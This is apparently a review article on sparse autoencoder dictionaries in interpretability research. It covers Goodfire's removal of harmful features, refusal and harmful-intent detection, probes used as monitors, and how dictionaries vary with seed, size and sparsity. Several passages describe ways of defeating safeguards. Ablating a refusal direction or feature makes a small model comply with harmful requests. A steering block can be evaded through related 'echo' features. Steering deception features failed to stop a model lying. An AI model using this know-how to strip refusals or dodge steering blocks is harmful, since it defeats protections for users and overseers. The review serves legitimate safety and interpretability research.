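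Removing these features hinders people who study the same subjects in order to prevent harm. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions related to toxicity in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and used them to steer the models away from toxic output. If they had used Goodfire's dictionaries, the features they needed might have been missing.

Removing features also makes negative results harder to interpret. DeLeeuw and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which lying helped it win. They searched Goodfire's labels for features related to deception and turned those features all the way down, then all the way up, but the model still lied. A feature for bananas, by contrast, did control whether the model mentioned bananas. The researchers suggest that the dictionary may not capture strategic lying or that the labels may be wrong.

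A third possibility is that Goodfire removed the relevant features as "malicious behaviors". This seems unlikely, since most of the harmful features were about crime and several deception features were still available, but nobody can rule it out without the list of removed features.

Goodfire responded by giving safety researchers access on request. This concession could be enough for someone studying toxicity, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to check the filtering, because Goodfire did the filtering and also decides who gets access. Goodfire says in its policy that it will evaluate requests carefully, but it gives no criteria.

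### Readable but not steerable

A service could instead leave harmful features visible but block users from steering them. On Ember this should have been technically simple, because reading a feature's value and changing it were separate functions. Researchers could then have tested whether a feature for violent crime was active on news reports, threats or ordinary questions. Goodfire could have withheld the graphic example texts while still showing the labels and values.

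This would have preserved most research on detection, but not experiments that change a feature to test whether it causes a behaviour. Letting users turn harmful features down but not up would allow work like that of Goyal and colleagues. However, suppressing a feature like the one behind Claude's methamphetamine refusal might make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

Users could also get around the block. Goodfire often found several "echo" features that were active on similar inputs, and turning up one of them was usually enough to steer the model. A user could try permitted features while watching a blocked one, and keep any that made it more active. To prevent this, the service would have to block whole groups of features and keep filtering the model's output, as Ember already did.

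None of this works once the dictionary can be downloaded, because anyone running Llama can then add a feature's decoder column to the activations. Publishing only the encoder row would do little to prevent this, since that row may point in a similar enough direction to steer with. So the compromise suits a closed model, whose developer controls every run, better than it suits Llama.

### Why an open model makes this milder

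Researchers who distrust Goodfire's choices can train their own dictionary on the same weights. Several groups have done this for the 8B model. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 dictionaries for the base version, which has no chat training, and EleutherAI trained its set, *sae llama 3.1 8b 32x*, on about 8.5 billion tokens of web text.

The closest match to Goodfire's dictionary is a set by Andy Arditi and Chen for the chat version of Llama. Neuronpedia's *fall update* lists this set for seven layers, including layer 19. One of its layer 7 features has the automatic label "toxic" on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's dictionary also covers layer 19, so a researcher could take harmful-content features from Arditi and Chen's dictionary for that layer and test how well Goodfire's can reconstruct their directions.

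A rival dictionary may divide concepts differently, so it would not reproduce the removed features exactly. Training one for the 70B model also takes much more computing power, because someone has to run that model over all the training text. But these are practical problems, and researchers don't need permission from Goodfire or Meta to look at the activations.

### When the service goes away

By February 2026, Goodfire had added a note to its research posts that its dictionary demo and API "have been deprecated". The note doesn't include a reason or an end date for existing users. The open dictionaries are still available, but Goodfire published their labels only through Ember, and the download pages still directed readers there.

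Neuronpedia had begun hosting the 70B dictionary in November 2025, with steering and new labels. A Gemini model wrote the label for Neuronpedia's feature 65279, "running large models", whereas Claude had written Goodfire's labels. A study that recorded feature numbers should be fairly easy to repeat on Neuronpedia, provided the numbering is the same. If a study recorded only labels, someone will first have to work out which features those labels referred to.

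In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used Ember to steer six features related to deception and roleplay in Llama 3.3 70B. They set each feature to values between −0.6 and +0.6, with ten runs per setting, and asked the model whether it was conscious. Suppressing the features made it answer yes almost every time, and amplifying them made yes answers much rarer.

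One of the six had the label "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", the same label as a feature that had no effect on lying in DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiment. The model had different tasks in the two experiments, so the results could both be right. Checking this would require running both tests with the same feature and settings. Ember's scale for steering strength may not carry over to other tools, so a value like 0.6 would need recalibrating.

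This is tedious but possible with Llama's weights and the open dictionary. If the model had been closed, outside researchers would have had no activations on which to repeat either experiment after the service ended.

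## Refusal and harmful intent: concepts that dictionaries missed

Goodfire removed features on purpose, but a dictionary can also lack a safety-relevant concept that nobody removed. To show that a concept is missing, researchers have to find it in the raw activations and then look for it in the dictionary. Three groups did this on open models in 2024 and 2025.

### Two dictionaries and one refusal direction

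Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-building instructions. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier isolated a "refusal direction" in these models' activations. Removing this direction makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for this direction in two dictionaries they had trained for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small open model. Both cover the same middle layer, have 32,768 features, and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings, so they differ only in their training text. One was trained on The Pile, which the researchers treat as web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chats that Goodfire also used.

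To compute the refusal direction, they ran the model on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and took the activation on the last token of each:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmful}}) - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmless}})$$

They then did the same with the rebuilt activations. The decoder's offset is the same for every token, so it cancels, leaving a sum over features:

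$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \delta_1\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \delta_2\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \delta_F\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the average value of feature $i$ on the harmful instructions minus its average value on the harmless ones. If a dictionary captures refusal well, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is close to $\mathbf{r}$ and a few features account for most of it.

The chat dictionary's $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ was much closer to $\mathbf{r}$ in both angle and squared error. The researchers also tried to rebuild $\mathbf{r}$ from only the features with the largest differences, choosing the best weight for each. They needed more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to beat a single feature from the chat dictionary.

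The usual quality measures give little warning of this:

| Dictionary's training text | Text used for the test | L0 | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

On chats, the two dictionaries differ by about one percentage point in loss recovered. An outsider who saw only those scores would have no reason to think that just one of them has a clean refusal feature.

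The features were also harder to recognise as related to refusal in the web-text dictionary. In the chat dictionary, the two features that rose most on harmful instructions are active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. In the web-text dictionary, one of the top two is often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other on line breaks, often in text related to chemistry.

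The web-text dictionary did have a feature that partly matched the refusal direction. It often activates on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and Kissane and colleagues think it represents harm in general. An auditor who searched the labels for harm would probably find this feature and might assume it tracks harmful requests, but a news report about a bombing could also activate it.

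To compare the two features, the researchers removed each feature's direction from every layer of the model and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature got past refusals more often than removing the web-text feature, and even slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself. They warn that the model is tiny and often not very competent at answering harmful requests.

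Their explanation is that text about harm is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary of limited size doesn't learn a feature for them. Templeton and colleagues saw the same frequency effect but couldn't tell whether it came from the dictionary's training text or the model's. The Qwen experiment changed only the dictionary's training text, so the dictionary's text matters by itself. A dictionary trained on chats, using activations from the base version of Qwen, which has no chat training, even did better than one trained on web text using activations from the chat model.

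This makes it more plausible that a developer could keep a concept out of a dictionary, deliberately or not, through its choice of training text. Developers also seem able to expand a dictionary's coverage of a subject this way. Kissane and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic researchers that adding synthetic text about biological weapons gave a dictionary more features on that subject.

The weaker results from web text cannot be due only to its lack of special tokens, which was Goodfire's explanation. Kissane and colleagues wrapped their web text in Qwen's chat format, so both dictionaries were trained on such tokens.

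The evidence comes from one small model, with one dictionary per training dataset and an older type of SAE. Krzyzanowski first noticed the problem in a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, where the refusal direction was also spread over many features. It's also uncertain whether researchers should look for a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them makes the model refuse more. A dictionary that reconstructs one of these directions badly might reconstruct another better.

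### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, for example after a jailbreak. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore tested whether dictionaries capture harmful intent, regardless of whether the model refuses (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025, *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*).

They worked with layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character, to some of the harmful requests. They also made prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

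The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from other sources and included jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. This is closer to what a safety monitor would face, since attackers keep inventing jailbreaks.

The team measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. A linear probe on the raw activations got 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on out-of-distribution prompts.

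Probes that read a single feature were generally much worse and failed to fit even the training prompts, although the best feature from a dictionary trained further on chats came close in some cases. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite, thinking that a probe limited to a few interpretable concepts would be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

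One possible cause was the dictionaries' training text. The team had started with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public dictionaries. Those for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. Further training on real chats helped, in line with the Qwen result, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training a dictionary from scratch on chats did about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the chats made no significant difference. So in this case, the team could not get a good enough feature just by training the dictionary on more examples of the concept.

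The dictionary might have kept the information but spread it over many features. To check, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which contain everything the features can express together. On new prompts of the same kind, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the raw activations. Out of distribution, they scored 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the one trained further on chats.

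A loss of 0.048 from 0.999 leaves about 0.951, so the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rises from roughly 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 20. This suggests that the reconstruction error contained some of the information that made the raw probe robust to new jailbreaks. An outsider with both the feature values and the decoder could compute $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and train the weaker probe, but not the stronger one.

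A probe that read only the token marking the end of the user's turn did about as well as one that searched the whole prompt, and the team suspects that the model gathers information about harm on that token. This is a further problem for people who rely on labels, because Claude, which labelled features for Goodfire, often gave poor labels to those active on such tokens.

Smith and colleagues are unsure why the dictionaries did worse, but they suspect there were several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of features for it. The dictionaries may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. The difference matters to outsiders because a developer could fix only the second problem by training better dictionaries.

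The dictionaries did help reveal flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues from the data. This also made the linear probes more reliable, so the comparison slightly understates what the features contributed.

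Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They wrote that they did not expect SAEs to be "a game-changer for interpretability" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They based the decision partly on other groups' negative results, because they did not think their own were enough to justify it. They said they were not giving up on SAEs, which they still expected to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour.

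The linear probe's success may be the more important result for safety. Smith and colleagues expect that companies could already use such probes in frontier models as monitors that need little compute. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also reports AUROC scores above 0.9, including on held-out data, for linear probes that detect harmful intent before the model starts its answer. These scores are lower than Google DeepMind's, but they support the claim that harmful intent is usually easy to read from raw activations.

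### A comparison on 113 datasets

Refusal and harmful intent could be unusually hard for dictionaries to capture. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of concepts with 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows from another. The study used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

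For each dataset, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, and trained a probe on those. They compared it with logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and four other common classifiers, all trained on raw activations.

They imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They asked whether this researcher would get better test results with feature probes among the options. This prevents a common mistake in simply counting which method won, because with enough dictionaries to choose from, one will beat the baseline on a given test by luck.

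With plenty of balanced data, the imagined researcher chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected features to be more useful under harder conditions, so they tested four:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels were wrong.
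- **Shift:** the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

Features did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of the first three conditions. In tests of shift on eight datasets, probes on features often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

One of those datasets shows how a feature can fail in another language. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the dictionary had a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. The feature scored 0.99 on English text, so an auditor who tested it only in English would have thought it nearly perfect. It scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all for French.

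In other cases the feature worked but its label was wrong. The feature that best identified places in Italy scored 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would not have found it.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that features were slightly better than raw activations at detecting misuse of biology. They used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which features did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also used a better method of combining tokens for the raw activations. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern in the project, where promising results for SAEs kept disappearing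 once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

They do not claim to have shown that dictionaries are useless. They note that another group got better results from features on safety-relevant datasets, though against baselines that read only one token. A well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical contains many wrong labels, and they found that on the mislabelled sentences a single feature was considerably more accurate than a probe on raw activations. A plausible reason is that the probe had learned from the wrong labels, while the dictionary was trained without labels.

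### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which concept they wanted. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dictionary's advantage is in finding concepts researchers haven't specified. The negative results come from tests that supply a concept for the method to detect, steer with or remove, while the positive results come from tests in which the researcher has a question and the method has to supply the concepts.

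One of their examples is a project to find which concepts predict whether people click on a news headline. The researchers might have known what surprise is without thinking to test for it. A dictionary could suggest it, whereas they would have had to think of surprise themselves before using a linear probe for it. Another example is Anthropic's work on what a model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

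Peng and colleagues do not dispute the negative results. They note that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on the raw activation can be expected to detect a known concept better. They add that newer work reports better results for dictionaries on known concepts too, especially when cost is taken into account.

This argument is a convincing defence of dictionaries, and it fits Google DeepMind's experience with the question marks. But ordinary linear probes can also reveal such giveaways. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary feature to discover that the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it was most active. That approach needs raw activations and a labelled dataset to start from, and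 it yields one broad direction rather than a dictionary's many separate features.

The argument is weaker for outsiders who have only the dictionary. Many of their questions are about known concepts, such as whether the model internally represents a request as one for a weapon, or its own answer as false. For those questions, the evidence favours raw activations. Outsiders can use a dictionary to find unexpected concepts, but only those it has learned, and they can't tell from the dictionary which concepts are missing.

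### Newer results

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap between feature probes and probes on raw activations in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. They randomly replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with dots to stop the dictionary from merging concepts that often occur together. On the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, this improved the average score of feature probes by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Probes on raw activations still did better on both models.

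The same trade-off appears for other concepts. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For Gemma 2, a probe on features was less accurate than one on raw activations but easier to interpret, because nearly all its weight fell on a handful of features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studies whether a model recognises that it can answer a question. Raw activations again gave better results within each type of question, and the features transferred inconsistently to other types.

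*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, raises a more basic doubt. It tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data, but a dictionary can evidently score well and still miss most of the features.

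Linear probes, however, need labelled examples, and examples of the most worrying behaviour may be rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples of spam or of dishonest answers. For dishonesty, they used Llama 3.3 70B and included a probe on Goodfire's dictionary. Adding many negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the average score of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They caution that spam is a simple concept and that success on it does not guarantee success on new and complex forms of misbehaviour.

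### What an outsider can conclude from finding nothing

Suppose an outside researcher wants to know whether a closed model recognises harmful requests in French. The developer's dictionary has a feature labelled "harmful requests", and it stays at zero on every French prompt. The model may not recognise these requests, or the feature may work only in English, as in the living room example. The dictionary may also have scattered the concept over dozens of features, as with refusal in Qwen, or a better feature may have a misleading label, as in the Italy example. A researcher who has only the labelled features would see the same zero in each case.

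Finding a feature for a concept is more informative than failing to find one. Features are computed from activations, so if a feature separates harmful from harmless prompts on the researcher's own test set, the activations must also contain information that separates them. This does not prove that the model uses that information or that the feature's label is correct.

A researcher who can get the values of all features on their own prompts can do better than searching the labels by training a probe on those values. In Google DeepMind's experiment, this worked well as long as the prompts resembled the training data. OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 would not be enough to train such a probe because it includes only one feature in 256.

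However, a mediocre score would still be hard to interpret. An outside team with only the Gemma 2 dictionary, including its decoder, would have scored about 0.95 on the new jailbreaks and might have reported that they partly prevent the model from representing harmful intent. The developer might then try to retrain the model to detect such prompts. With raw activations, the team would have scored 0.999 and concluded that the model represents the harmful intent almost every time, in which case the developer could just add a monitor.

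A linear probe on raw activations can also miss a concept that is in another layer or in a form the probe can't read. But the researcher can then try other layers and other kinds of probe, as far as the developer's access allows. With one activation per prompt, Google DeepMind's whole experiment, including validation, would need 8,910 activations from a single layer, while training a large dictionary takes billions.

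## Retraining a dictionary on the same model: how much changes

Someone who gets billions of activations can train a second dictionary for the same model and compare it with the developer's. If the same features turn up in both, they probably reflect something in the model. If they don't, the developer's dictionary is only one of many ways to describe the model. Researchers have made this comparison on open models by changing one training choice at a time. The Qwen experiment changed the training text, and the remaining choices are the random seed, the number of features and the sparsity setting.

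### A different random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Each dictionary in the main pair had 32,768 features for the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of The Pile in the same order.

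Each training run produces features in a different order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers paired the features once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is much closer than expected by chance, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of axes are almost at right angles.

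By this definition, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, making nine in total. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added dictionary, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Training a few more dictionaries would therefore not collect every feature.

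Some of the unmatched features are probably useless, since their labels scored lower on average. But others were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 on a test of whether a language model can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. An outsider who received only the second dictionary and searched it for court citations might conclude that the model has no such concept, even though the dictionary could still express it through several other features.

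The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, although some fairly common features also had no counterparts in the other dictionaries. If this pattern holds in larger models, chance would most affect whether a dictionary includes the rare concepts that it is already likely to miss.

The share of features common across seeds fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on feature strength, the type Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, had more features in common than TopK dictionaries, the type OpenAI used for GPT-4. But both companies' dictionaries are far larger than any in this study, so it is hard to guess how many of their features would reappear with a different seed.

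A developer can also hide the effect of the seed without meaning to. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every dictionary in Gemma Scope with the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

### A different number of features

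The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet showed that a larger dictionary can divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting, and can also add concepts that a smaller one lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called stitching to tell these two effects apart. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 features, and turned smaller ones into larger ones step by step:

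1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity was below 0.7, they classified the feature as novel. Otherwise, they treated it as a new version of something the smaller dictionary already had.
3. They added the novel features to the smaller dictionary one at a time, which on average reduced its reconstruction error.
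4. They swapped the remaining features in groups, removing the old versions as they inserted the new ones. Without the removal, the dictionary would have represented the same thing twice and its error would usually have grown.

They chose the threshold of 0.7 after checking how adding individual features affected the error. They chose 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries after the same check, so the boundary between "novel" and "new version" is partly a matter of judgement.

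Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding them reduced the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10%. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 on text where this feature was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So some of the smaller dictionary's error came from missing a concept altogether.

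Leask and colleagues found that concepts also combine as dictionaries grow, so even a very large dictionary may not contain every concept as a separate feature. They illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though it has no separate feature for blue.

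To find such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained what they call a meta-SAE, which learns to rebuild the decoder directions of another SAE instead of activations. It had 2,304 features and rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, using about four features for each. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the direction for the Android operating system into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

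The researchers showed the parts' labels to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and asked it which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of what the larger dictionary had learned did not break down into these parts.

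Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied two small models, and none of their dictionaries was near the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Their GPT-2 dictionaries were much less sensitive to the seed than the Pythia ones, with 94% of features having a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute high agreement between seeds in earlier GPT-2 work to smaller dictionaries and the older type of SAE. So a dictionary that hardly depends on the seed can still depend heavily on the size its trainer chose.

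### When one feature takes over from another

The preference for fewer active features can also stop a feature that tracks a concept well on most text from activating on particular words, because a narrower feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and studied it with spelling, where the right answer is always known.

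Researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words and examined its layer 3 activations with a Gemma Scope dictionary. Feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S", since it was active on most words that do. But it stayed at zero on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe on the raw activation detected the S. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", was active instead.

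The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for an initial S. That is only about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510, but feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of S. Zeroing feature 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter of "short" from feature 1085.

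A simplified calculation with the loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries shows why training produces this. Suppose the model has one direction for an initial S and another for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation is the S direction alone on "snake" and the sum of the two directions on "short". A tidy dictionary has a feature along each direction. In an absorbing dictionary, the "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, and the encoder turns the S feature off whenever the word is "short".

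| Feature value | Tidy dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" on "snake" | 1 | 1 |
| "Short" on "snake" | 0 | 0 |
| "Starts with S" on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. But on "short", the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for the tidy dictionary and only $1.41\lambda$ for the absorbing one, so training favours the absorbing one.

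Someone who reads only feature values would see a zero for "starts with S" on "short" and might conclude that the model has not registered the first letter. The example texts for the "starts with S" feature would not reveal the gap. The other feature's label, "short", is correct but doesn't show that the feature also encodes the initial S. With the decoder, an outsider could check which other features have directions similar to that of feature 6510, but they would first have to suspect that something was missing.

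The same could happen with more important concepts. A dictionary's deception feature might not activate on some kinds of fraud because each of those kinds has its own feature. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where researchers need a feature to activate every time the concept appears, but they demonstrated absorption in language models only for first letters.

"A is for Absorption" reports feature absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. The paper measures how often it happens by taking the words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly, then counting those on which every main feature for that letter was silent and one other feature had taken over. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. It is probably an underestimate, because it excludes words on which several features take over together or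 the main feature is weakly active. In Gemma 2 2B, the measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for silent features without choosing a concept in advance. For each feature, they had a language model read 15 passages that activate the feature and write ten similar ones, then checked how many of the new passages also activated it. Of the 1,347 easily interpreted features they tested in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

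Most features did well, but the researchers had to exclude rare features and those that did not respond to shortened passages, which removed 79% of their sample. As a check, people rated new passages without knowing which ones had activated the feature. They found 79% of the passages that failed to activate it indistinguishable from the originals, nearly the same as the 83% for passages that did. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. An outsider with level 2 access could run this test on a closed model, since it requires only example texts and feature values on new prompts.

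### Too few active features

If sparsity causes absorption, allowing more active features might reduce it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that many dictionaries allow too few active features, and that the error reported for these dictionaries can hide the problem.

They work through a small case in which the dictionary may use only one feature per token. Concept A appears alone on 40% of tokens and with concept B on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. A feature that points exactly along A has a squared error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.4 across all tokens. If the feature mixes A and B in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises to 0.31 when A is alone but falls to 0.08 when both are present. This lowers the average to about 0.15, so training pushes the feature toward the mixture, even though no concept in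 the model corresponds to it.

The same happened with artificial data containing 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary trained with 11 active features at a time recovered all 50. When training allowed only five, the dictionary learned mixtures of features instead. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features limited to five at a time, so a developer choosing by this error would discard the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active features also produced mixtures, but the dictionary still recovered many features correctly.

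Mixing also affects negatively correlated concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect, for example, that a feature for French poetry could include a negative component for Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together. Steering with such a feature would push the model in several directions at once, and they suspect this is one reason steering with features has often been disappointing.

Nobody knows the correct number of active features (L0) for real models, so the researchers estimated it from the decoder. When features are mixtures, many of them share components, which makes their decoder directions more similar. The researchers trained dictionaries at many sparsity settings and measured the average similarity between these directions. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results suggested an L0 of about 200–250, and probes on features also worked best in roughly that range. Most public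 dictionaries they checked had an L0 below 100.

They warn that the curve often has a broad minimum, so it is more useful for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one. The figure of 200–250 also applies to one layer of a small model, so it is not enough to determine whether Goodfire's or Anthropic's dictionaries are too sparse.

The best setting may also depend on the concept. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter features in Gemma Scope at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones, and the results also differed between letters. They cautioned against treating these values as optimal.

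### Measuring and improving consistency

Some researchers think these results call for better training and reporting. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that trainers should routinely measure how well their dictionaries agree across runs. They propose a score based on the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries, as in the Pythia experiment:

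$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{F} \left|\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the first dictionary, and $\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the second under the pairing $\pi$. The score is 1 if the dictionaries differ only in the order, scale and sign of their features.

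With suitable training choices, TopK dictionaries for a language model reached a score of about 0.80. This score is an average similarity, so it can't be compared directly with the share of features that matched in Llama, which was only 30%. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a partner with a similarity of 0.80, in which case all the decoder directions would pass the 0.7 threshold. It could also mean that 80% of the features match perfectly and the rest point in unrelated directions.

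Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. Suppose every activation is exactly the sum of at most $k$ features, and no two different combinations of that size produce the same activation. Then, given enough varied data, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly must have the same features. In their test on artificial data with 16 true features, TopK dictionaries recovered those features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the older type of SAE.

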